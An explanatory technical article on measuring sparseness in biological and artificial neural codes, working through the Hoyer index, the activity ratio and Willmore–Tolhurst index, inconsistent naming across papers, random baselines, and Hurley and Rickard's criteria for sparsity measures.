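# Measuring the sparseness of neural codes and activations: the Hoyer and Willmore–Tolhurst indices and what depends on the choice

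## What sparseness means and which numbers can be scored

A neural code represents each input, such as a picture or a word, by the activity of many units. A unit is any element whose activity is a number, such as a neuron with a firing rate, a channel in an artificial network, or a latent (an internal variable) of an autoencoder. The code is sparse when a few of its values account for most of the activity and the rest are at or near zero. The simplest way to measure sparseness is to count the active units. Graded indices, such as the Hoyer and Willmore–Tolhurst indices, also take into account the strength of each activity. Both methods start from a list of numbers, and authors have used "sparseness" to describe at least three different lists.

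### Why anyone wants a sparse code

*Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) places sparse codes between two extremes. In a local code, every item has its own unit, which makes the code easy to read but limits N units to N items. In a dense code, about half of the units are active for any item. N on-off units can then form 2^N patterns, but decoding requires reading the whole population, and two patterns become ambiguous when superimposed. A sparse code keeps most of the capacity while avoiding most of these decoding problems. For example, 100 on-off units can represent only 100 items in a local code, but can form 75,287,520 patterns when exactly five are active at a time.

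Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that brains might work this way. David Field later argued that simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to edges, have receptive fields well suited to producing sparse responses to natural images. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and Field trained a model to reconstruct natural images with a penalty on activity, and the image elements it learned resembled the receptive fields of simple cells. Olshausen and Field (2004), in *Sparse coding of sensory inputs*, gave four possible advantages of such codes: more storage in associative memories, a representation that makes the structure of natural signals explicit, easier readout at later stages, and lower energy use.

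Researchers who try to explain artificial networks came to sparse codes through a different problem, the difficulty of interpreting single neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class this as a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. If the hypothesis holds, it makes sense to look for a dictionary, a learned set of directions whose weighted sums reproduce the layer's activations.

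A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns such a dictionary. Its encoder turns a layer's activations into a code with several times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each latent by that latent's direction and sums the results, which should approximate the original activations. Training in the standard version minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the latents' magnitudes. A penalty on the number of active latents would be closer to the aim, but that number stays the same when an active latent changes slightly, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent can't use it. The "top-k" version sets the number directly by keeping the k largest latents for each input and setting the others to zero. Barez and colleagues report that values of k from 32 to 150 are common.

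The SAE's code is sparse, but the layer it encodes can still be dense, with every neuron active on every input. A sparseness score for the latents is therefore no evidence of how sparse the neurons' activity is.

### The table of responses and its three vectors

Suppose an experimenter shows a set of inputs to a set of units and records the responses in a table, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) made such a table in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, with 806 photographs of objects as the inputs and 674 neurons in a high-level visual area of the monkey brain as the units. Each entry was the neuron's mean firing rate in a 140-millisecond window, over about ten presentations of the photograph.

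A row holds the responses of all units to one input. Its score, the population sparseness, is high when only a few units respond strongly to that input. A column holds the responses of one unit to all inputs. Its score, the lifetime sparseness, which Lehky and colleagues call selectivity, is high when the unit responds strongly to only a few inputs. The same formula can be used for both. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, for example, uses one formula in which n is the number of stimuli for lifetime sparseness and the number of units for population sparseness. Perhaps for that reason, experimenters and modellers long treated the two as interchangeable, although they can be entirely uncorrelated.

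Population sparseness describes how much of the system an input engages, so it is relevant to energy use and readout. Lifetime sparseness describes how specific a unit is, and it depends on which inputs the experimenter chose to show. It also varies with the time scale of measurement, which is one reason Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, consider it the more ambiguous quantity.

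The remaining vector, which holds an explanation atom's weights over the neurons of a layer, is not in the table. An explanation atom is the smallest piece that an explanation uses, such as a single neuron, a dictionary element or an SAE latent. A single neuron has one weight of 1 and the rest 0, while a dictionary element may have weights on a few neurons or on all of them. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) calculate the Hoyer index of each element's weights over the neurons of a layer in an image-recognition network, then average over the elements. They call this average "axis-alignment", which fits because a high value means that the elements lie close to individual neurons. It does not measure how often an element is active.

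These weights can be sparse or dense regardless of how sparse the activity is. In *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (2004), which introduced the Hoyer index, Hoyer gives the example of a doctor who explains patients' symptoms by underlying diseases. Most diseases are rare, so each is present in few patients, but one disease may cause many symptoms. The activity (which patients have the disease) is therefore sparse, while the weights (which symptoms it causes) are dense. Hoyer writes that the question "what exactly should be sparse?" has no general answer and that the experimenter must choose.

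The result depends on which numbers are made sparse. Hoyer used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates each image as a weighted sum of basis images and allows no negative numbers in the basis images or the weights, called coefficients. On a set of face photographs, Hoyer fixed the sparseness of the basis images at 0.8 and obtained local parts of faces. When the same value was imposed on the coefficients instead, each basis image covered the whole face.

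Hoyer describes sparse coding as using few units to represent a typical data vector, which is population sparseness, but constrains each component's coefficients across all the data, which is lifetime sparseness. Hoyer's data table has inputs as columns, so "row" and "column" may not mean the same thing in another paper. It is safer to check whether the index is computed over units, inputs or weights.

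Thom and Palm (2016), in *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning*, make a similar distinction for whole networks, between few neurons being active at a time and each neuron having few connections. They too apply Hoyer's index to both.

### Three small tables

Tables of zeros and ones are enough to show that row scores and column scores can differ. The Hoyer index and the length-corrected Willmore–Tolhurst index are both 1 for a vector with a single non-zero entry and 0 for a vector whose entries are all equal and non-zero. The tables below contain only these two kinds of vector and vectors of zeros.

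**One each:** every unit responds to a different input.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Row score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Column score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

**Always on:** one unit responds to every input.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Row score |
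|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Column score | 0 | none | none | none | |

**All at once:** all units respond to the same single input.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Row score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
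| Input 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Input 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Column score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

Both kinds of sparseness are at their maximum in the one-each table. *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding* (2020) reports a roughly similar pattern in practice, with around 4% of a dictionary's elements active for a typical image and most elements active less than 5% of the time.

The always-on table has perfect population sparseness but is useless as a code because all four inputs produce the same pattern. Real codes are never this bad, but some codes with sparse rows do contain units that are active on a large share of inputs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines dense SAE latents, which fire on more than a tenth of tokens (the word pieces a language model reads). In the model's final layer, the study found 114 latents that raise or lower the chances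 of large sets of next tokens with the same initial letter, and 21 of these were dense. A score calculated only along rows would not reveal these dense latents.

All-at-once is the reverse case, in which every unit is perfectly selective but all units respond to the same single input. Foldiak and Endres use perfectly correlated units as a counterexample of this kind. They argue that a learning rule that only makes each unit selective can produce such a code, and that ruling it out takes a further requirement, such as accurate reconstruction of the input.

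Averaged counts are the same for all three tables. Each has four ones in sixteen cells, so on average 25% of units are active per input, and each unit is active for 25% of inputs. Foldiak and Endres note that these two averages always agree for on-off units, because both equal the number of ones divided by the number of cells. The spread around the average can still differ. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compares types of SAE that all have 32 active latents per token, so the mean firing frequency of a latent is 32 divided by the number of latents, whatever the type. But the median latent fired on 0.24% of tokens in the study's own gradient-based type, 0.43% in a top-k SAE and 1.10% in an "e2e" (end-to-end) SAE. The gradient-based type also had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens.

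The entries marked "none" come from vectors of zeros. Both indices divide one total of the activity by another, which for these vectors means dividing zero by zero, so Thom and Palm define Hoyer's index only for non-zero vectors. How the analyst treats silent units can change the average. In the always-on table, average lifetime sparseness is 0 if the analyst drops the three silent units and 0.75 if the analyst counts them as maximally sparse. *Distinct inhibitory neurons differently shape neuronal codes for sound intensity*, a study of the auditory cortex, sets negative responses to zero and then scores only neurons with at least one positive response. Silent cells can also be missed during recording. Lehky and colleagues' procedure would have missed any cell that had no spontaneous activity and did not respond to the images shown while the electrode advanced, though they expected such cells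 to be few.

For SAEs the gap can be large. According to Barez and colleagues, dead features, which are latents that never or almost never fire, can make up 10–50% of a poorly tuned dictionary. They mention firing on fewer than 0.01% of inputs as a possible cut-off. A latent that fires once in a million tokens has a lifetime sparseness of exactly 1, but a latent that fires on none of them has no score.

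### Counts, graded indices and thresholds

L0 is the number of non-zero values in a vector, so a lower L0 means a sparser vector. Some authors count the zeros instead. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) uses non-zeros in its text but zeros in its table of measures, so that larger values in the table mean sparser vectors. For vectors of zeros and ones of a given length, the Hoyer and Willmore–Tolhurst indices express L0 on a different scale. When the non-zero values differ in size, the two indices also depend on those sizes, which L0 ignores.

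Adding a little noise to the vector (1, 0, 0, 0) might give (1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). This raises L0 from 1 to 4, the value for a fully dense vector, but lowers the Hoyer index only from 1 to 0.97. Hurley and Rickard object that L0 treats an infinitesimal value like a large one, and call L0 "completely inappropriate" when noise is present. The usual fix is to count only values above a threshold, but the count then depends on the threshold. For the noisy vector, a threshold of 0.02 gives a count of 1, and a threshold of 0.005 gives 4.

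Zylberberg and DeWeese calculate "activity sparseness", the share of units that are inactive for a given input, and find that it rises with the threshold. They also note that a population in which a few units respond strongly and many respond weakly can have a graded population sparseness near 1 but a low activity sparseness. Recordings can also contain false zeros. In the experiment of Lehky and colleagues, a single spike in ten presentations corresponded to 0.7 spikes per second, the lowest nonzero rate the method could measure, so some of the zeros may have been weak responses. They excluded the zeros when they fitted probability distributions to the firing rates.

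Counting the nonzero values (L0) works well for a top-k SAE, which sets its unused latents to exactly zero. It fails for the hidden activations of most current language models. These models typically use smooth activation functions (SiLU or GELU), which leave many values near zero but none at exactly zero (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025, *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*). L0 therefore equals the length of the vector for practically every input.

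Szatkowski and colleagues instead use a relative threshold, the "top-p" rule. It keeps the largest magnitudes until they add up to a fraction p of the total and sets the rest to zero. Sparsity is then the share of zeros. The result still depends on p: on the noisy vector above, p = 0.95 keeps one value and p = 0.99 keeps three. To choose p, they run the model with the reduced activations and find the highest share of zeros at which it retains at least 99% of its original performance, which they call "critical sparsity". This measures how much activity can be removed with little loss of performance, rather than how unevenly the activity is spread.

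## How to calculate the Hoyer and Willmore–Tolhurst indices

Both indices measure how uneven a vector's values are, using three quantities: the number of values (n), the sum of their magnitudes (L1) and the square root of the sum of their squares (L2). Suppose four units respond to an input with the values [0, 1, 3, 5]. Here n = 4 and L1 = 0 + 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. The squares add up to 0 + 1 + 9 + 25 = 35, so L2 = √35 ≈ 5.916.

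### The Hoyer index

Hoyer defined the sparseness of a vector as

H = (√n − L1/L2) / (√n − 1).

For the example, L1/L2 = 9/5.916 = 1.521 and √n = 2, so H = (2 − 1.521)/(2 − 1) = 0.479.

H depends on the vector's values only through the ratio L1/L2. This ratio is 1 when a single value is non-zero, because L1 and L2 are then equal, and √n when all magnitudes are equal. The rest of the formula reverses this range and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. Doubling every value, reordering the values or changing their signs does not change H.

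The statistician Rick Wicklin remarks in *Hoyer's sparseness measure* (2026), a tutorial for the software company SAS, that Hoyer's paper does not explain why he chose the formula. The paper only specifies the scores at the two extremes, and other formulas, such as length-corrected W, give the same scores there.

The choice makes more sense in view of what Hoyer wanted to do with it. Ordinary non-negative matrix factorization tends to produce sparse factors, but the user can't choose how sparse. Hoyer wanted to set the degree in advance, and an index that depends only on L1 and L2 makes this easy. For a chosen H, the formula gives the L1 that the vector must have:

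L1 = L2 × (√n − H × (√n − 1)).

After a learning step, Hoyer's algorithm replaces the vector with the closest non-negative vector that has this L1 and the required L2. It first adds the same amount to every value so that the values sum to the L1. It then moves the vector away from the point where all values are equal until it has the required L2. If any values are now negative, it fixes them at zero, corrects the sum over the remaining values and repeats the move.

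Raising the example's H to 0.8 without changing its L2 requires L1 = 5.916 × 1.2 = 7.099. Three rounds of the algorithm turn [0, 1, 3, 5] into [0, 0, 1.34, 5.76]. Hoyer tested vectors of up to 10,000 values and found that a few rounds were enough.

### The activity ratio and the Willmore–Tolhurst index

W comes from a theory of memory. Treves and Rolls (1991), in *What determines the capacity of autoassociative memories in the brain?*, calculated how many patterns of activity a network can store if it has to retrieve each one from a fragment. Simpler models of such memories had used neurons that are either on or off, and the fraction of neurons that are on was an important quantity in them. Real firing rates are graded. Treves and Rolls therefore used a ratio that also works for graded rates, the squared mean rate divided by the mean squared rate:

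a = (L1/n)² / (L2²/n).

When all active neurons fire at the same rate, this activity ratio equals the fraction of neurons that are active. If 20 of 100 neurons fire at rate 1 and the others are silent, the mean and the mean square are both 0.2, so a = 0.04/0.2 = 0.2. For four neurons with rates [0, 1, 3, 5], a = (9/4)²/(35/4) = 5.0625/8.75 = 0.579.

In the theory, a is the property of the code that matters most for storage. When a is small, the maximum number of patterns per modifiable synapse grows in proportion to 1/(a ln(1/a)), so lowering a from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies it by about five. The exact shape of the firing-rate distribution had only limited effects. Unlike H, a has the justification that it predicts how much a network can store in these models.

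Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli in the Primate Temporal Visual Cortex*, calculated this ratio for neurons in monkeys. They showed the monkeys 23 pictures of faces and 45 other pictures, and recorded from neurons they had selected for responding more to faces. In their calculation, n is the number of pictures, so the score describes lifetime sparseness. The average a was 0.65, which they interpreted as a rather distributed representation.

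When Rolls and Tovee subtracted each neuron's spontaneous firing rate and set negative results to zero, the average fell to 0.33, so the same recordings look about twice as sparse after this step. They put more weight on the absolute rates. Subtraction causes problems when a picture lowers a neuron's firing below its spontaneous rate, and in network models the next synapse receives the absolute rate.

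A low a means a sparse vector, which is awkward for something that Treves, Rolls and Tovee all call "sparseness". The Willmore–Tolhurst index reverses the direction:

W = 1 − a.

For the example, W = 1 − 0.579 = 0.421. W uses magnitudes, so it also works for vectors with negative values.

Rolls and Tovee count it as an advantage that a makes no assumption about the number of stimuli, since its maximum is always 1. Its minimum does depend on that number, however. A vector with one non-zero value has a = 1/n, so W can't exceed 1 − 1/n, which is 0.75 for four values. Length-corrected W divides by this limit:

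length-corrected W = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n).

The corrected score for the example is 0.421/0.75 = 0.562. The correction raises the score by 25% for five stimuli, but by only 0.1% for a population of 1,000 units.

### The same names for different formulas

"Willmore–Tolhurst index" is not a settled name. In *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* (2012), Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst use the formula 1 − a, without a length correction, and call it the "Vinje and Gallant sparseness measure". Other papers, including *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, use Vinje and Gallant's names only for the length-corrected form.

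The name "Treves–Rolls" is even more ambiguous, because it can mean any of the three quantities. *Creative destruction*, a simulation of traffic on the mammalian brain's wiring, uses it for *a*. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation*, which models learning in the visual cortex, calls 1 − *a* the "modified Treves-Rolls" metric. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) calls the length-corrected form the "Treves–Rolls sparseness index". It also defines "sparsity" as the percentage of neurons above a threshold, which falls as a code becomes sparser.

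Papers also use Hoyer's name for measures other than H. *Sparse and Local Networks for Hypergraph Reasoning* (2023) credits Hoyer with a measure that equals 1 − H, so larger values mean denser vectors. Yang, Wen and Li (2019), in *DeepHoyer*, give the standard H but use "Hoyer regularizer" for the ratio L1/L2 and "Hoyer-Square" for its square. *Low-Latency Activation-Regularized Sparse Neural Operators with Distillation Assistance* (2026) reports "Hoyer metric" values of 4 and 2, with 2 for the sparser vector. These can't be values of H, which never exceeds 1, but they could be values of L1/L2 or its square.

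| Name in the paper | Quantity | Score of [0, 1, 3, 5] | A higher score means | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treves–Rolls measure | a | 0.579 | denser | *Creative destruction* |
| Modified Treves-Rolls | 1 − a | 0.421 | sparser | *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* |
| Vinje and Gallant measure | 1 − a | 0.421 | sparser | *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* |
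| Vinje and Gallant definition | (1 − a)/(1 − 1/n) | 0.562 | sparser | *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* |
| Treves–Rolls sparseness index | (1 − a)/(1 − 1/n) | 0.562 | sparser | *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* |
| Hoyer measure | 1 − H | 0.521 | denser | *Sparse and Local Networks for Hypergraph Reasoning* |
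| Hoyer regularizer | L1/L2 | 1.521 | denser | Yang and colleagues |
| Hoyer-Square | L1²/L2² | 2.314 | denser | Yang and colleagues |

An index's name is therefore not enough to reproduce a score. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* avoids the problem by printing the formulas for both the "activity ratio" and the length-corrected index.

The formula for the length-corrected index in *Target-dependent routing of sensory information in the olfactory system* is missing a factor of 1/n in front of the ratio. As printed, it gives −1.75 for the example and can never give a positive score, although the text describes a range from 0 to 1. Squaring each value before adding, instead of squaring the sum, would also make the index useless, because the ratio would be 1/n and the length-corrected score 1 for every vector.

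Testing the code on a few short vectors catches such errors. For [1, 0, 0, 0], H, W and length-corrected W should be 1, 0.75 and 1. All three should be 0 for [1, 1, 1, 1], and they should be 0.479, 0.421 and 0.562 for [0, 1, 3, 5]. Wicklin's function returns a missing value for a vector of zeros, and it clips results to between 0 and 1 because rounding can push a score slightly outside that range.

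A test vector with a negative value is also useful. For [0, 1, 3, −5], W is still 0.421 if the code takes magnitudes. *Topological Reorganization of Odor Representations in the Olfactory Bulb* instead sets negative values to zero before applying the length-corrected formula. The vector then becomes [0, 1, 3, 0], with W = 0.6 before length correction. If the code does neither, the positive and negative values nearly cancel in the mean and W rises to 0.993. Length correction raises this to 1.32, above the index's maximum of 1.

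### The geometry of L1/L2

A two-unit example shows what L1/L2 measures. We can plot the two responses as a point, with one unit on each axis. Scaling both responses by the same positive factor doesn't change the ratio, so we can rescale the point to lie on the circle of radius 1. There L2 = 1, so for non-negative responses L1/L2 is the sum of the two coordinates. It is 1 at (1, 0), rises to √2 ≈ 1.414 at (0.707, 0.707), halfway round the quarter circle, and falls back to 1 at (0, 1).

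L1/L2 and H depend only on the direction of the response vector. The vectors (1, 3) and (10, 30) lie on the same line through the origin, so both have L1/L2 = 1.265 and H = 0.360. A vector is dense when it points along the diagonal, where all units respond equally, and sparse when it points along an axis, where only one unit responds.

The same geometry holds for any number of units. Let φ be the angle between the vector of magnitudes and the diagonal (1, 1, ..., 1). Then L1/L2 = √n × cos φ, so a = cos² φ and W = sin² φ. For [0, 1, 3, 5], φ is about 40.5 degrees.

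Yang and colleagues use the two-dimensional picture to explain why L1/L2 works differently from L1 as a training penalty. L1 is lowest only at the origin, so lowering it shrinks all the values. L1/L2 is lowest everywhere along the axes, so lowering it turns the vector towards the nearest axis. L0 also has its lowest non-zero value along the axes.

### How the two indices are linked

H and W contain the same ratio, and four lines of algebra connect them.

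1. Cancelling one factor of n in the activity ratio gives a = (L1/n)²/(L2²/n) = (L1/L2)²/n.
2. Multiplying by n and taking the square root gives L1/L2 = √(n·a).
3. Putting this into Hoyer's formula gives H = (√n − √(n·a))/(√n − 1) = (1 − √a) × √n/(√n − 1).
4. Since a = 1 − W, it follows that H = (1 − √(1 − W)) × √n/(√n − 1).

For the example, √(1 − 0.421) = 0.761 and the last factor is 2/(2 − 1) = 2, so H = (1 − 0.761) × 2 = 0.478, which matches the earlier 0.479 apart from rounding. If a paper reports only H, a reader can calculate W = 1 − (1 − H × (√n − 1)/√n)².

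At a fixed n, H rises whenever W rises, so the two indices always rank single vectors of the same length in the same order. Length-corrected W also gives this order, because at fixed n it is W times a constant. Agreement between H and W on such a ranking is therefore not additional evidence for it. The order can reverse when comparing vectors of different lengths or averages over many vectors.

The two indices space vectors differently along their scales. In a long vector with 10% of its units active at equal strength, W is 0.90 and H is about 0.68. With 1% active, W is 0.99 and H is about 0.90. Differences between very sparse codes can therefore be visible in H even when they look negligible in W.

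The activity ratio is also tied to a more familiar statistic, the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the magnitudes divided by their mean. The mean square of any set of numbers equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation. Dividing the squared mean by this sum gives

a = 1/(1 + CV²).

In the example, the mean is 2.25 and the standard deviation is 1.920, so CV = 0.853 and a = 1/1.728 = 0.579. The standard deviation must be the version that divides by n. The sample version, which divides by n − 1 and is the default in much statistical software, would give a = 0.507.

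*Representation Learning using Event-based STDP* (2017) calculates *a* in this way under the name "breadth tuning". It interprets values above 0.5 as meaning that most neurons fire and values below 0.5 as meaning that most do not. This interpretation is correct for on-off neurons but not for graded ones. For example, if graded responses follow an exponential distribution, their standard deviation equals their mean, so CV = 1 and *a* = 0.5 even though every neuron is active.

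### Hoyer-square as an effective number of units

Multiplying a by n gives the quantity that Yang and colleagues call Hoyer-Square:

n·a = L1²/L2².

The effective number of active units runs from 1 to n. If k values are equal and the rest are zero, it is exactly k, whatever the length of the vector. It never exceeds L0, the number of non-zero values, and is lower when those values are unequal. For example, [0, 1, 3, 5] has three non-zero values but an effective number of 2.31, because the unit with response 1 adds little.

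Converting H to an effective number makes it easier to interpret. In a vector of 400 values, H = 0.8 means L1/L2 = 20 − 0.8 × 19 = 4.8. The effective number is 4.8², or about 23, so the vector is about as uneven as one with 23 equal values and 377 zeros.

The same quantity appears in compressed sensing, the reconstruction of signals from few measurements. *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (2012) calls it "numerical sparsity" and recommends it over L0 for real signals, in which no entry is exactly zero. According to that paper, its value is about k for a vector with k large coordinates and the rest small.

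But the sum of the small coordinates also has to be small. With ten values of 1 and 990 values of 0.01, the small values add up to 9.9, almost as much as the large ones, and the effective number is 39 instead of 10. If the small values are 0.001, it is 12. So a wide layer with a few strong units and weak background activity can have an effective number much higher than the number of strong units.

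Yang and colleagues used Hoyer-square to remove unnecessary weights from networks. It has the same range as L0 but changes smoothly, so gradient descent can lower it. Lowering it shrinks weights whose magnitude is below L2²/L1 and enlarges those above. For [0, 1, 3, 5] this threshold is 35/9 ≈ 3.89, so the 1 and the 3 would shrink and the 5 would grow, whereas an L1 penalty would shrink all three.

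In a small digit-recognition network with 266,200 weights, training with Hoyer-square left 4,600 non-zero weights and training with L1/L2 left 6,000, both at 98.4% accuracy. The two penalties rank any two vectors in the same order, so the difference must come from the size of their gradients. Because Hoyer-square is the square of L1/L2, its gradient is the L1/L2 gradient multiplied by twice the ratio, which makes it relatively stronger where the weights are still dense.

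### Scores of unstructured data

Random numbers can reach a score such as W = 0.5, which may sound fairly sparse, without any structure in the code. The values below assume a long vector and follow from the mean and mean square of each distribution. ReLU is a common activation function that sets negative values to zero.

| Independent random values | a | W | H for large n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and a maximum | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.134 |
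| Gaussian with mean 0 | 0.637 | 0.363 | 0.202 |
| Exponential | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.293 |
| Gaussian with mean 0, after ReLU | 0.318 | 0.682 | 0.436 |
| Gaussian with mean one standard deviation below 0, after ReLU | 0.092 | 0.908 | 0.696 |

The Gaussian row agrees with the 0.64 that *Creative destruction* gives for *a*. That value holds for magnitudes; the signed values average zero, so *a* would also be zero if it were calculated from them.

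The activity ratio a of a whole vector equals the share of non-zero values times the activity ratio of those values alone. ReLU sets half of the Gaussian values to zero and doesn't change the distribution of the remaining magnitudes, so a drops from 0.637 to 0.318. Treves and Rolls used the same kind of mixture for firing rates, with a share 1 − 2a of silent cells and exponential rates in the others. At a = 0.1, 20% of the cells are active, compared with 10% in an on-off code with the same a. With no silent cells, the mixture becomes a plain exponential with a = 0.5.

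The right baseline depends on the kind of values. For signed values, the Gaussian row is a first reference. For example, *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) calculates H for the last hidden state of language models, and a hidden state of 4,096 independent Gaussian values would score about 0.205. The reference is much higher for activations after ReLU, and a negative shift of the inputs raises it further. Comparing a layer before ReLU with a layer after it could therefore show a large rise in sparseness that comes entirely from the activation function.

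The exponential distribution is a natural reference for firing rates. Foldiak and Endres note that it approximates many recorded distributions and carries the most information for a given mean rate. Exponential rates give W = 0.5, so by this index a neuron is more selective than the reference only if its W is higher. The raw firing rates of Rolls and Tovee, with an average W of 0.35, are below the reference.

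The H of a short vector should be compared with a baseline for vectors of the same length, because the average H of independent Gaussian values depends on n. It is 0.302 for n = 4, 0.261 for n = 12, 0.222 for n = 100 and 0.209 for n = 1,000. Length-corrected W has the advantage of averaging 0.363 for Gaussian values at every n, although duplicating a vector still changes its score. H also varies widely by chance between vectors of only four values, so little can be concluded from the example's H of 0.479.

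When no simple distribution fits, the baseline can come from the data. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) examined whether the 12 attention heads in each layer of an image-recognition transformer specialise. An attention head is one of several parallel parts of a layer that combine information from different places in the image. They summed each head's contributions to the network's output and calculated H over the 12 sums. To get a baseline, they repeated the calculation with the same dimensions divided into 12 random groups.

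The real heads scored slightly higher than the random groups, but the difference was well within the variation over the dataset, and Melander and colleagues concluded that the heads specialise very little. Without the random groups, a reader might have taken a positive H as a sign of specialisation. Shuffling the 12 sums would not have given a useful baseline, since neither index depends on the order of the values.

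Missing baselines also explain most of the uncertainty over whether the visual cortex is optimised for sparse activity, according to Berkes, White and Fiser (2009) in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*. They compared sparseness between ferrets at different stages of development and between rats under different levels of anaesthesia, rather than judging a single absolute score.

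## Which properties each index has

Two indices can both give 0 when all values are equal and 1 when only one value is non-zero, yet give different scores in between. Hurley and Rickard therefore compared fifteen measures against six criteria, each of which specifies how the score should respond to a simple change in a vector. The economist Hugh Dalton proposed versions of four of them in 1920 for measuring income inequality, and the other two come from a 2004 paper on speech signals. Criteria for incomes also apply to codes because a few units hold most of the activity in a sparse code, much as a few people hold most of the wealth in an unequal society.

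### The six criteria

Each criterion below changes the responses [0, 1, 3, 5].

- Robin Hood: moving activity from a stronger unit to a weaker one lowers the score, provided the stronger unit stays ahead. Example: [0, 2, 3, 4].
- Scaling: multiplying all values by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged. Example: [0, 2, 6, 10].
- Rising Tide: adding the same positive amount to all values lowers the score, unless the values were all equal. Example: [1, 2, 4, 6]. A constant background firing rate has this effect.
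- Cloning: joining the vector to an exact copy of itself leaves the score unchanged. Example: [0, 1, 3, 5, 0, 1, 3, 5].
- Bill Gates: once a value is large enough, any further increase in it raises the score. Example: [0, 1, 3, 20].
- Babies: adding a silent unit raises the score. Example: [0, 1, 3, 5, 0].

The Cloning example in Hurley and Rickard's preprint is unsuitable for repeating the comparison. It compares [0, 1, 3, 5] with [0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 5], which is not a clone because 3 and 5 appear only once. Even the Gini index, which meets the Cloning criterion, changes from 0.472 to 0.567 on this pair.

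### The Gini index and kurtosis

The Gini index is a common measure of income inequality. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* defines it as the average gap between two incomes picked at random, as a fraction of twice the mean income. For a vector of n magnitudes, this is

G = (sum of the differences between all pairs) / (n × L1).

The six pairs in [0, 1, 3, 5] differ by 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 and 2. These add up to 17, so G = 17/(4 × 9) = 0.472. Hurley and Rickard use an equivalent formula that is faster for long vectors. It sorts the magnitudes from the smallest, c₁, to the largest, cₙ:

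G = 1 − 2 × Σ (cₖ/L1) × (n − k + ½)/n.

G can also be read from a graph of the share of total activity contributed by the weakest 10% of units, the weakest 20% and so on. The graph is a straight diagonal when all units respond equally and a curve that sags below that diagonal when they don't. G is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal.

Like W, this version of G can't exceed 1 − 1/n. *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* (Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues, 2015) uses a version equal to G × n/(n + 1), which gives 0.378 for the example. Another version divides G by 1 − 1/n, which gives 0.630 for the example and exactly 1 for a vector with one non-zero value. Neither of these two versions meets Cloning.

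Kurtosis is the mean fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian distribution, and many authors subtract 3 so that a Gaussian scores 0. The fourth power gives great weight to values far from the mean, so if responses are positive and negative in equal measure, a high kurtosis indicates many values near zero and a few large ones.

Kurtosis can mislead when applied to firing rates, which are never negative. A vector with nine zeros and a single 1 has a kurtosis of 8.11, but so does a vector with nine 1s and a single zero, because each has one value far from the rest. W is 0.9 for the first vector and 0.1 for the second. Maronidis, Chatzilari and colleagues (2016), in *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity*, note that kurtosis was proposed for data with a single, symmetric peak.

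Hurley and Rickard avoid this problem by not subtracting the mean. Their version, κ4, is the sum of the fourth powers divided by the square of the sum of squares. For the example, κ4 = 707/35² = 0.577. κ4 also leaves out a factor of n, which affects two of the criteria.

| Criterion | New vector | Score should | H | Length-corrected W | W | Gini | κ4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | [0, 1, 3, 5] | | 0.479 | 0.562 | 0.421 | 0.472 | 0.577 |
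| Robin Hood | [0, 2, 3, 4] | fall | 0.329 | 0.402 | 0.302 | 0.361 | 0.420 |
| Scaling | [0, 2, 6, 10] | stay | 0.479 | 0.562 | 0.421 | 0.472 | 0.577 |
| Rising Tide | [1, 2, 4, 6] | fall | 0.278 | 0.345 | 0.259 | 0.327 | 0.483 |
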